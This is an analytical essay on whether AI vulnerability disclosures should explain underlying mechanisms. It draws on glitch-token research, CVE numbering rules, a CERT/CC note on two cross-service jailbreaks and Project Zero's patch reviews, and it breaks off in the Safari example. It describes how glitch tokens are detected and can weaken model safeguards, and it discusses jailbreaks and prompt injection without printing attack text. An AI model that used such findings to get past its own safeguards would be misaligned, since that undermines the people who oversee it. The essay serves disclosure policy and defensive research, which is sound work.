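# Should published AI vulnerability disclosures be required to explain the underlying mechanism?

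## What a vulnerability disclosure says, and what it means to explain one

A vulnerability disclosure is a report that a system contains a vulnerability, meaning a condition that lets someone violate the system's security or safety policy. The conventions for such reports are about thirty years old in ordinary software, but people are still working them out for AI systems. A researcher who finds that certain inputs make a language model misbehave can report the phenomenon (the observable misbehaviour, and the input or situation that leads to it) along with a way to block it. The researcher can also report the mechanism, which is a causal account of why the phenomenon occurs, specific enough to predict what would change if someone altered a part of the system. Finding the mechanism takes longer, and sometimes nobody manages it. Whether a published disclosure should have to include one depends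 on who reads disclosures and on how thorough the explanation would have to be.

### The parts of a disclosure and its readers

A full disclosure includes the name of the affected system, a description of the phenomenon, steps for reproducing it, a severity rating, a mitigation and a statement of the cause. The reproduction steps often include a proof of concept, a working attack built only to demonstrate the problem. A mitigation is any measure that blocks or weakens the attack, whether or not it removes the cause.

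Most disclosures contain less than this. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists three things that readers now expect in an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database: a standard product name, a severity score, and a weakness type from CWE, a public catalogue. The weakness type comes closest to a cause, and the rules for the underlying CVE records call for a type or a cause. AI reports can contain even less. One entry in AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, identifies an OpenAI model, the company hosting it and an automated test for data leakage. It records that the model passed 254 of 256 attempts, but its description and metrics don't explain why the other two failed.

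Disclosures are thin partly because of the technology. Cattell and colleagues point out that repairing a machine-learning model may mean retraining it or redefining its purpose, and that there is often no clear line between an exploited model and one making its usual mistakes. Many models also run as closed services whose versions users cannot see, so outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem after the developer changes something.

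Readers of a disclosure want different things. The developer wants to repair the system, and other developers want to know whether their own systems share the vulnerability. Users need to decide whether to change what they do. Researchers want to reproduce the result, governments want to judge how serious it is, and attackers read whatever is public. In *Securing AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that disclosures serve vendors too much and users too little. Vendors often cannot fully patch a machine-learning system, which leaves users and their security teams to decide how to respond, so CSET wanted disclosures to emphasise mitigations over patches.

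Coordinated disclosure is the standard way to manage these conflicting interests. The finder tells the developer first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo.

### Four depths of explanation

| Depth | What the author supplies | What a reader can then predict |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | A category from a catalogue | Which standard tests apply; very little about this particular system |
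| Conditions | The inputs, settings and versions with which the attack works | Whether the same attack will work again on the same system |
| Causal account | The feature of design or training that produces the phenomenon | Which other inputs and systems will fail, and what change at the source would prevent it |
| Internal account | The computation inside the model, tested by altering it | What happens when a developer changes particular components |

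A harmless-looking failure from early 2023 has since received all four treatments. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, could not repeat certain words. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other words produced evasions or insults. Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Each of these odd words was a single token in the 50,257-entry vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. People now call them glitch tokens.

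### Glitch tokens as a label and as a list

garak, an open-source scanner for language models, includes a glitch-token test. It consists of a fixed list of strings, a few ways of asking a model to repeat them, and some tags. The tags, according to garak's package page, come from catalogues and rules such as CWE and the EU AI Act. A developer whose model fails can file the failure under the right heading, but nobody could work out a new glitch token from the heading. The useful line in the documentation is the remark that models with the same tokenizer will probably fail on the same strings, and that is already a piece of a causal account.

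One label can also cover unrelated problems. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, described strange replies from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to one short message, and suspected that the model was treating the message as an unfinished text and continuing it. That explanation does not involve rare tokens, yet Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. If Hruss is right, fixing one problem would not help with the other.

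Rumbelow and Watkins mostly documented, with care, the conditions under which the failure occurred. They asked a GPT-3 model, with its randomness set to zero, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand, which they then gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. Of the 374 tokens that still failed, they judged about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were fragments such as "ysics", which came back as "physics". They also noticed that many of the weird tokens sat near the centre of the cloud of embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent its tokens.

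A list is limited because it describes the systems on which it was tested. Rumbelow and Watkins noted that OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, while the models in its developer playground still misbehaved. In June, Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior* showed GPT-4 garbling a username from the February list. Filtering known words out of requests has the same limit. Regularities apply a little more widely than lists. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a detector on the observation that glitch tokens cluster among the embeddings. Its precision reached 99.44% at best, so false alarms could be very rare, but on average it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens.

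### What the cause predicted

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation": OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text, so some tokens rarely appeared in training. Readers explained in the comments that several of these tokens were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Its busiest members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so the tokenizer treated their names like common words. Someone then presumably filtered the number-only comments out of the training text, so the names almost never appeared in it.

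Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this cause into a detector. In most models, if a token never appears in the training text, the only thing training does to its input embedding is weight decay, a routine that shrinks weights a little at each step. The embedding's length therefore drifts towards zero, or stays at its small starting value, and a very short embedding marks a suspect. Some models use one matrix both to read tokens and to produce them. There, training pushes all the never-used tokens in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens they knew to be unused, calling the result *u*, and ranked every other token's vector *e* by its cosine distance from that average:

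1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that make a normal token very likely. A token counted as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

For OLMo, a model with public training data, they could check the reasoning directly, and the indicators tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Prompting with all 49,575 eligible tokens turned up 191 failures; the 2% shortlist alone contained 175 of them. Across the models they studied, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The counts ran from 6 confirmed out of 1,280 tested in AI21's Jamba v0.1 to 3,161 out of 5,117 in Google's Gemma 2B. The most telling comparisons are between models that share a vocabulary:

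| Model | Origin of its vocabulary | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | Reused from GPT-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |

The comparison between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is the closest thing here to an experiment. They have essentially the same vocabulary but different training text, and OLMo has nearly eighteen times as many failures. They also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but the change is in the direction the cause would lead us to expect, and nobody could have predicted it from a list of bad words.

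The explanation also applied to models whose weights Land and Bartolo could not inspect. They took tokens they had found in open models with the same vocabulary and showed that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidates that they derived from its tokenizer, and the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a new tokenizer, failed on none. To address the problem at its source, they advise developers to build the vocabulary from text that resembles the training text and to look for under-trained tokens in small trial runs before the expensive full run.

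### Inside the model, and the limits of knowing why

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2's internal activity on 6,425 glitch tokens with its activity on as many normal ones. The two differed most in the later layers, close to the output. The researchers then pushed the abnormal values back towards the range that normal tokens produce, which repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average across five models. This is decent evidence that the abnormal activity helps cause the failures, and also that the explanation is incomplete, since about half the tokens were not repaired.

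Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, raised the figure to 86.88% by training small add-on modules in the same late layers. The modules switch on only when a glitch token is present. This repair works better but arguably explains less, since the modules can be trained to produce the right answers without anyone learning what went wrong.

The newest results also complicate the causal explanation. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues tested ten models on repeating, spelling and counting the characters of every token, and between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary failed at least one task. That is far above Land and Bartolo's range, but the test is broader, and between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only at counting. The number of failing tokens also varied with model size. With the same vocabulary, Llama 3.1 had 22,026 in its 8-billion-parameter version and 15,878 in its 70-billion-parameter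 version. Under-training explains the severe cases well, but probably not all the cases that now go by the same name.

Knowing the cause also did not lead directly to a working fix. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, so Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that produced glitch tokens in two models, which let the affected words reach the model in familiar pieces. About 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens recovered, but the overall failure rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91% in one model and from 11.86% to 12.74% in the other. Some of the deleted merges were also needed to build normal tokens. The fragment "rastructure", for instance, is a glitch token but also a step in assembling "Infrastructure", which works normally. The researchers knew from the cause where to intervene, but they found a working fix by trial and error. For each glitch token, they searched for a replacement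 sequence that made the model behave correctly, and they applied it only where that token occurred. This repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens and harmed no normal ones.

### Three positions on requiring the cause

People who want every disclosure to explain the cause argue that nobody can judge a fix without it. A mitigation aimed at the known attack can leave open every variant, meaning a different attack on the same cause. Glitch tokens are a good example. When ChatGPT was working normally again in February 2023, anyone who knew the cause would still have expected trouble wherever the same mismatch between vocabulary and training text remained, while an outsider could easily have thought the problem was solved.

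On the outcome-oriented view, a violated security property is enough to make something a vulnerability. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) give the example of a command that leaks sensitive data, which is a vulnerability whether it tricks a database or a language model. They contrast this with the view that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules a model has learned from data. That dispute is about whether AI needs its own disclosure policies, and only indirectly about whether a report must explain a cause, but the outcome-oriented argument applies to both questions. There are also practical reasons not to require a cause. A report that must wait for one may never appear, and *GlitchPatch* shows that researchers can choose and check a repair almost entirely by behaviour.

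Tang and colleagues could do so because a vocabulary is finite, and they tested every entry, up to 262,144 of them. Nobody can list every possible jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. When there are too many possible attacks to list, a behavioural test covers only the ones someone thought of. This strengthens the case for asking about causes, although causes are also hardest to find in these cases.

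Others fear that explanations help attackers. That fear is reasonable even for glitch tokens, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found can weaken models' safeguards. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, they report effects that carry across model families and into commercial and moderation systems. Anyone can find such tokens by running Land and Bartolo's public detector. But Rumbelow and Watkins had found theirs by trying the whole vocabulary without a theory, so the explanation made an already possible search easier for attackers. Developers gained more from it, because only they can change the vocabulary or the training text. CSET even urged researchers to publish more proofs of concept, arguing that machine-learning exploits are brittle outside the laboratory. Its examples of what makes them brittle, such as varied lighting and redundant sensors, are less reassuring for chatbots, where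 an attack may be text that anyone can copy.

The worry about attackers is a reason not to publish the mechanism, but it is no reason to keep it from the developer. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder can send the developer everything at once, publish the phenomenon and the mitigation when the embargo ends, and hold the mechanism back for longer. Someone could therefore sensibly support a rule that finders explain the mechanism to the developer without supporting a rule that they explain it to the public. But outsiders cannot use a private explanation to check the fix, and the finder needs someone to send it to. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined, 36% had no disclosure policy.

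Knowing only the symptom also leaves open which developers to tell. *One Bad Token* reports that nine providers were notified. A finder who knew only that ChatGPT mishandled some odd usernames would have written to OpenAI, but one who knew that the fault lay in a vocabulary and its training text would also have thought to write to Microsoft, because its Phi-2 model reuses GPT-2's tokens.

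## Software vulnerability records: a rule that asks for a type or cause

Software security already has a disclosure rule that mentions causes. The rule, which took its present form in August 2026, applies to CVE records, the public entries that give software vulnerabilities standard identifiers and list basic facts about them. It is much weaker than a duty to explain the mechanism, but organisations have applied earlier versions to tens of thousands of records a year, so there is some evidence of what such a requirement achieves.

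### How a CVE record comes about

CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. Many of them supply the affected software. Others are open-source projects, security researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out their duties, and version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August. In these rules, "must" marks a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice.

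A record usually starts with a report to the supplier. If the supplier is a CNA, it gets the first chance to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability and to assign an identifier. If the problem is already public and the supplier declines, or does not respond within 72 hours, an organisation higher in the programme must decide instead. A CNA that has made an identifier public should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, describe the vulnerability in prose, give its type or cause, and link to a public reference.

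The person who understands a flaw often doesn't write its record. The CVE Program's *CVE DQAF Role Inventory*, a draft list of people who work with these records, includes a security engineer who reproduces the vulnerability, confirms the root cause and gives the technical content to the record's author. So the supplier will often know the cause by the time it publishes, and it decides separately how much of that to disclose. The list also includes exploit developers, who use the records to build working attacks.

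### What rule 5.1.7 requires

Rule 5.1.7 requires a CNA to specify the "type or cause" of the vulnerability and recommends using the CWE catalogue to classify it. The previous version of the rules, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, required only the type. The new wording adds the cause as an alternative, so a CNA can still comply by naming only the type. Because using CWE is not mandatory, a few words of plain text would be enough.

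The new rule 5.1.7.1 allows a CNA to state that there is not enough information to determine a type or cause, but only if it cannot determine the "problem type" at the time of publication. The CNA must add the type once it has enough information. This partly answers the worry that a report which must wait for an explanation may never appear, because the CNA can publish the record on time and add the type later.

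The duty to fill it is fairly weak, though. There is no deadline, nobody has to investigate, and in practice the CNA judges when the information is sufficient. The CNA must eventually add something, but a type is enough. If it learns the full root cause a year later, it is advised, but not required, to update the record if the new information is material. The CVE Board can revoke an organisation's status as a CNA for serious or repeated breaches, but that sanction is better suited to a careless organisation than to a single record with little detail.

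The rules don't require a CNA to publish an exploit, a proof of concept or steps for reproducing the problem. Rule 4.5.2.5 also allows CNAs to put additional information under access controls, so they can already publish a short public entry and keep a fuller explanation for the people who need it.

### A label and an explanation

CWE contains over 900 weaknesses on four levels of precision, from broad "pillars" down to "variants" tied to a particular language or technology. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains the catalogue, and its *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* recommends choosing a label from the two most precise levels. MITRE treats choosing a label as identifying the root cause, which is a loose use of the term. For an engineer, the root cause is the particular defect that someone must remove to close every route to the vulnerability.

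Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that researchers disclosed in 2014, shows how much a vulnerability's type can leave out about its cause. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds labels and severity scores to CVE records, files it under CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, which means that the program reads memory outside the area it should. The label is correct but identifies only a family of mistakes. The specific mistake was in a feature that let one computer check its connection to another by sending a short message and getting it back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL copied that many bytes into the reply without checking that the message was that long. A sender who overstated the length received whatever lay next in memory, which could include passwords and private keys. A programmer who reads this account knows what the fix has to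 check, and knows to look for variants in other code that uses a sender's stated length without checking it.

Labels can also be wrong, often because the person choosing one relied on the record's description. MITRE warns that many descriptions state the impact, such as "gain privileges", or the attacker's starting position, such as "unauthenticated remote attacker". Neither is a weakness, whereas "missing authentication" is. In the worked examples in its *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance*, MITRE tells analysts to ignore statements about what attackers can do, because these rarely help in choosing a label.

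The NVD label for CVE-2026-26014 gives the flaw's consequence instead of its cause. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, describe a flaw in software that encrypts messages with a method called AES-GCM. AES-GCM needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message encrypted with the same key. This software picked its nonces at random, so two of them could be the same, and an attacker who sees a repeat can recover the authentication key and forge messages. The NVD label was CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, although CWE has a separate entry for reusing a nonce, CWE-323. A developer who relied on the NVD label might try to store the key more safely, but the next repeated nonce would still expose it. If the developer knew the cause, they would change how the software picks nonces or replace the key before a repeat became likely.

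Sometimes, however, the label is the only part of a record that indicates the cause. The description of CVE-2024-0149, a vulnerability in an NVIDIA driver, mentions only unauthorised access to files and a limited disclosure of information. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model given only this description therefore chose CWE-200. NVD's analysts had chosen out-of-bounds read, which no reader could have worked out from the description. Even a rule that asks only for a category can lead a CNA to disclose useful information that it would otherwise have left out.

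### How often the labels are present and right

CNAs supply labels more often than they used to. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the publishing CNA provided a CWE label for 53% of the records in the 2024 dataset and 67% in the 2025 dataset, which covered 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025. The remaining third had no label from the CNA, although some of those records may have given the type in words. The labels also became more precise. Among labels for the 25 top-ranked weaknesses, the share that MITRE discourages, usually for being too vague, fell from 10.19% to 5.42%. A change in method explains only part of that drop.

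Many labels remain doubtful. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports that an automated scan flagged 9,468 of those 39,080 records, or 24%, because their labels were too abstract, often misused or at odds with keywords in the description. MITRE asked the 281 CNAs responsible to review them. Only 170 responded, covering 2,459 records, so the people closest to the product reviewed only about a quarter of the doubtful labels.

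Older records are worse. In *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, Şimşek, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of the more than 280,000 entries in the NVD as of December 2024 had a label that was invalid, too general or a placeholder. More than a quarter of all entries had placeholders, which NVD analysts use when no label fits or they lack information. The 55% figure probably makes current practice look worse than it is, because it includes records from as far back as 2002 and because NVD analysts normally choose from a simplified list of 130 weaknesses.

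A label can be valid and specific and still be wrong, which is the question Nong and colleagues set out to answer. They built a tool that reads the advisory, the patch and the vulnerable code, picks the CWE entry that fits best, and then judges whether NVD's label is defensible. They ran it on 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software:

| NVD label compared with the evidence | Share |
|---|---|
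| Exactly the entry the tool chose | 49.70% |
| Different, but defensible | 31.37% |
| Contradicted or unsupported by the evidence | 3.63% |

The first figure is less precise than it looks, because the tool chose the right entry for only 85 of 100 test cases. The last is more reliable because the researchers checked all 564 cases by hand and confirmed 434 as mislabelled, about 2.8% of the whole sample. The share of contradicted labels has risen from roughly 1–3% in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% since 2021. Of the details in a record, the CNA's identity was the best guide to the label's reliability. Labels were no more reliable for critical vulnerabilities than for medium-severity ones.

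NVD's checks also show large differences between organisations applying the same catalogue. In its audit of one CNA, *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), 59.5% of the labels compared matched those of NVD's analysts. Several mismatches concerned precision or a second weakness that the CNA had left out. In one case, VulnCheck had CWE-1282 where the analysts had CWE-1284, which looks more like a typo than a disagreement.

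These results suggest that requiring records to name a category produces labels that are usually defensible but often imprecise. But the best evidence comes from open-source software with public patches, where anyone can compare the label with the code. Outsiders can't do that with a model that runs as a closed service, so they couldn't repeat the audit by Nong and colleagues on the labels for most commercial AI systems.

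CWE has some entries for AI. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that mishandle deliberately altered inputs, CWE-1426 covers products that fail to check what a generative model produces, and CWE-1434 covers unsafe settings for running a model. CWE-1427 is the closest match for attacks on language models. It applies when the way a product builds prompts causes the model to fail to distinguish outside text from the developer's instructions. This describes more than the impact, but it does not explain why the model fails to distinguish them. A CNA could probably use CWE-1427 for a wide range of attacks and satisfy rule 5.1.7 each time.

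### Why counting depends on the cause

CNAs also need to know something about causes to count vulnerabilities. They once decided how many identifiers to assign partly by the type of vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed asking instead whether each vulnerability could be fixed independently of the others, and that test remains in the current rules. Under rule 4.2.11, CNAs should give independently fixable vulnerabilities separate identifiers. Under 4.2.12, a CNA that is uncertain whether two issues are independently fixable should assign only one. A CNA can hardly apply this test without some idea of what causes each problem, though it never has to publish that idea.

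Rule 4.2.13 extends the test to several products with the same vulnerability. If they share the vulnerable code, they share one identifier. If they don't, or if the CNA isn't sure, each should get its own. Rule 4.2.14 deals with products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or follow a specification. If there is no secure way to do so, the design is at fault and the CNA must assign a single identifier. If there is a secure way, the CNA must assign a separate identifier to each known insecure implementation. If the CNA can't tell, it should also assign separate ones.

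The CNA has more freedom when a fix is incomplete. Rule 4.2.8 lets it treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with a new identifier, or keep using the old one. Google's Project Zero team has found that some attacks already in use exploited flaws that remained because earlier patches missed the root cause. Under this rule, such a failure can appear in the records as one vulnerability or two.

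### Two jailbreaks and eight services

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and suppliers handle vulnerability reports, published a note that shows a difficulty with these rules. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, describes one jailbreak that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and another that worked on seven of the same eight. Because almost identical wording worked on all of them, CERT/CC inferred "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems", but it did not say what the weakness was.

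CERT/CC notified most of the developers on 6 March, 50 days before publication, but notified X only 17 days before. The note contains little information about fixes, and that information is not quite consistent. Its summary mentions statements from various vendors and changes to their services, but the vendor list contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. The other six developers listed have the status "Unknown". DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability". The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but also names its service among those on which the attack worked. Without an agreed cause, a reader cannot tell whether the changes removed the weakness or only blocked the wording that CERT/CC had tested.

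The note has no CVE identifier. If a CNA had wanted to assign one, the number would have depended on a judgement about the cause:

| What the CNA believes about the cause | Rule | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The services share the vulnerable code | 4.2.13 | 1 or 2 |
| They share no vulnerable code, or the CNA cannot tell | 4.2.13 | 8 to 15 |
| They follow a common design that nobody can use securely | 4.2.14 | 1 or 2 |
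| They follow a common design with a secure way of using it, or the CNA cannot tell | 4.2.14 | 8 to 15 |

The numbers are ranges because it is also uncertain whether a developer could fix one jailbreak without fixing the other. A CNA that doesn't know should treat the two jailbreaks as one vulnerability under rule 4.2.12. But if it also doesn't know whether the services share code, it should count each service separately under rule 4.2.13. A CNA that knew nothing about the cause would therefore create eight records, and it would be hard to see from any one of them that the weakness seemed to be common to all the services, which CERT/CC considered the most important fact.

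It is also unclear what "vulnerable code" means for a language model. An earlier version of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, allowed identifiers for "any code-based entity" and for the standards behind such entities. But a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that training produces, and separately trained models have different weights. They may still fail in the same way because their developers used similar text and training methods. A training method is not shared code, and it probably doesn't count as a specification either. Nobody knows whether it can be used securely, so the CNA is again in the "cannot tell" case.

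Knowing the cause would help in deciding how many identifiers to assign, but it would not always be enough. The cause of the severe glitch tokens is fairly well understood, and GPT-NeoX and OLMo have essentially the same vocabulary. Someone could treat that vocabulary as shared code and assign one identifier, or treat the fault as a mismatch between the vocabulary and each model's training text, which each developer can fix separately, and assign two. Both readings seem reasonable, because the rules were written for programs that either share a file or don't.

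Rule 4.2.8 has a similar problem. Suppose a developer blocks one of the two jailbreaks and a slightly different prompt works a month later. If both prompts exploit the same cause, the first fix was incomplete. Otherwise, the second prompt has revealed a new vulnerability. The developer has to know the mechanism to tell which of these happened.

### When getting past a safeguard counts

Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis of the type of technology, and it lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. Three members of the CVE Board discussed this neutrality in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. AI products do receive identifiers, such as CVE-2025-32711 for a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that involved prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material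 that the model reads.

For jailbreaks, rule 4.1.6 is a bigger obstacle. Under it, CNAs should not treat the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. The rule gives two examples of exceptions, a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented it. A safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful, seems to be an imperfect detection technique in this sense. It's less clear whether the rule also covers a model's own trained refusals.

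Before the August revision changed this test, the CVE Program's example of an exception was a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern but fails to do so. A finder could show that by comparing the supplier's claim with the product's behaviour, without explaining why the product failed. But to show that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, or that its implementation contains a specific vulnerability, the finder needs to know at least part of the mechanism. A finder may therefore now need to explain a jailbreak to get an identifier for it, even though the CNA can then publish a record that gives only a type.

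A finder who cannot explain the failure can still argue for an identifier under rule 4.4.3. Under that rule, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign one so that people can refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If nobody knows a jailbreak's cause, one CNA could reasonably refuse an identifier under 4.1.6 while another assigned one under 4.4.3.

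## Project Zero's zero-day reviews: patches that missed the root cause

A CVE record can identify a vulnerability's type, but it doesn't show whether the fix removed the cause. Checking that requires comparing the patch with the flaw. Since 2019, Google's Project Zero team has done this for many zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch existed. The team often found that the patch had left the root cause in place, but it is less clear whether publishing the cause would have prevented these incomplete fixes.

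### What a root-cause analysis involves

When someone catches a zero-day in use, Project Zero tries to identify the defect the attackers used. Stone, who started this work, published the template that analysts fill in. They first record the class of bug, how an attacker triggers it, what it allows, and whether the exploitation method is new. They then make informed guesses about how the attackers found the flaw, where similar ones might be, whether a design change could remove the whole class, and how a defender might have noticed the attack sooner. The first batch of reviews covered eight of the 20 zero-days the team counted for 2019.

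In a mid-year review, Stone (2022) called root-cause analysis a general prerequisite for variant analysis and patch analysis. In variant analysis, researchers look for the same mistake elsewhere, for instance by auditing the rest of the component or finding out why automated testing missed it. In patch analysis, they compare a proposed or released fix with the root cause.

Project Zero calls a patch complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and a comprehensive one applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) describes a series of Internet Explorer flaws for which Microsoft's patches failed both tests. The browser's script engine frees memory that a script has finished with, but it failed to track certain variables,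 so a script could keep using memory after the engine had freed it. Microsoft's September 2019 patch did not stop the proof-of-concept script for the flaw it was meant to fix. A second patch in November fixed that flaw and one variant. By January 2020 attackers were exploiting another variant, which required only a small change to the proof-of-concept script. Google attributed this exploit and three earlier ones, going back to December 2018, to a single attacker.

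### How many zero-days were variants

Project Zero counted how many of each year's detected zero-days were variants of vulnerabilities that were already public. The figures come from Stone's two reviews and from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023):

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
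| 2022, whole year | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were related to flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. In those cases, the vendor knew that a capable attacker was interested in that code.

But "variant" is a wider category than "incomplete patch". At least two of the 17 were flaws that a vendor had fixed and later reintroduced. One of the six variants in 2020 was in Apple's copy of font software that Apple and Microsoft had both taken from Adobe over twenty years earlier. The related flaw had been in Microsoft's copy, so no Microsoft patch could have fixed Apple's. Stone also doubts that attackers ever exploited another of the six, in Firefox, because nobody she knew of could trigger it without shutting down the process. If we leave out the Firefox case and don't count Apple's as a variant, the share for 2020 falls to 4 of 23, or 17%.

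The denominators matter more because they count detected attacks, not patches, so the 2022 figure doesn't mean that 41% of patches fail. Attackers prefer methods that take little effort, such as exploiting a variant of a known flaw, so variants could make up a large share of attacks even if very few patches were incomplete. To estimate how often patches fail, someone would have to take a sample of patches and test each one. The rise from 25% to 41% is also ambiguous. Google suggested that vendors might be fixing flaws less thoroughly, attackers might be exploiting more variants, or defenders might have become better at detecting and recognising them.

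The count of variants for 2022 appears to be the last. Google moved the programme from Project Zero to its Threat Analysis Group in 2023 and published the next review jointly with Mandiant, a security firm it owns. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 for that year. It also gave 106 for 2021, where the earlier series had 69, so the totals from before and after the change aren't comparable. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, March 2026) counted 90 zero-days for 2025 and sorted them by product, type of flaw and attacker, but did not give the number of variants.

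### A Windows patch that closed one route

Win32k is the part of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that manages windows on the screen. A program can ask for extra memory for a window. Windows stores the location of that memory in one field and uses a flag to mark whether the field holds an address in the program's memory or a position in the kernel's. The kernel is safe only if the field and the flag agree.

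Jin's *CVE-2021-1732* explains how the flag and the number in the field could come to disagree. While creating a window, the kernel called back to the program to allocate the extra memory. During that callback, a malicious program could make another request that switched the flag to "kernel position", and then return any number. The kernel stored the number in the field without resetting the flag, and later treated it as a position in its own memory. An attacker could use this to gain full control of the machine. Jin's team at the security company DBAPPSecurity discovered the exploit in December 2020, and Microsoft released a patch in February 2021.

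According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the patch made the function that creates windows check that the flag had not changed during the callback. This stopped the known attack, but other kernel functions, including ones for menus and tooltips, made the same callback without such a check. RyeLv's *CVE-2022-21882* describes how a program could use them to produce the same mismatch, after which the attack could continue much as before. Unit 42's *Inside Win32k Exploitation* recounts that RyeLv had found this route for a hacking contest in October 2021, and Google lists the flaw among the zero-days that attackers used in 2022. Microsoft's January 2022 patch put a check in the callback function itself, which all these routes share.

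People outside Microsoft could have known the cause throughout this period. DBAPPSecurity published a technical write-up on 10 February 2021, eleven months before the second patch, and Jin (2022), in *The Journey Of Hunting In-The-Wild Windows LPE 0day*, refers to it for details. The CVE record would have been much less useful. In the copy that the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL keeps, *CVE-2021-1732 (GCVE-0-2021-1732)* (2021), the description only repeats the title, and the types are out-of-bounds write and "Elevation of Privilege", which is an impact.

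Jin's analysis for Project Zero advises auditing every way the flag could change around the callback, which looks right in hindsight. The analysis is undated, so the advice may have come too late to help. The entries for patch analysis and variants found are both "N/A", so including a patch analysis heading in the template was not enough to get one done.

### A Safari fix that developers later undid

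By contrast, the original fix for CVE-2022-22620, a flaw in Apple's Safari browser, was good. Stone (2022) traced the flaw's history through nine years of changes to WebKit, Safari's engine.

WebKit manages some of its memory by reference counting. It counts how many parts of the program are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. In 2013 Sergei Glazunov, who later joined Project Zero, reported that WebKit read a saved browsing history entry without counting that use. A web page could run a script during that operation and replace the entry. The count then fell to zero, WebKit freed the memory, and the operation kept using it.

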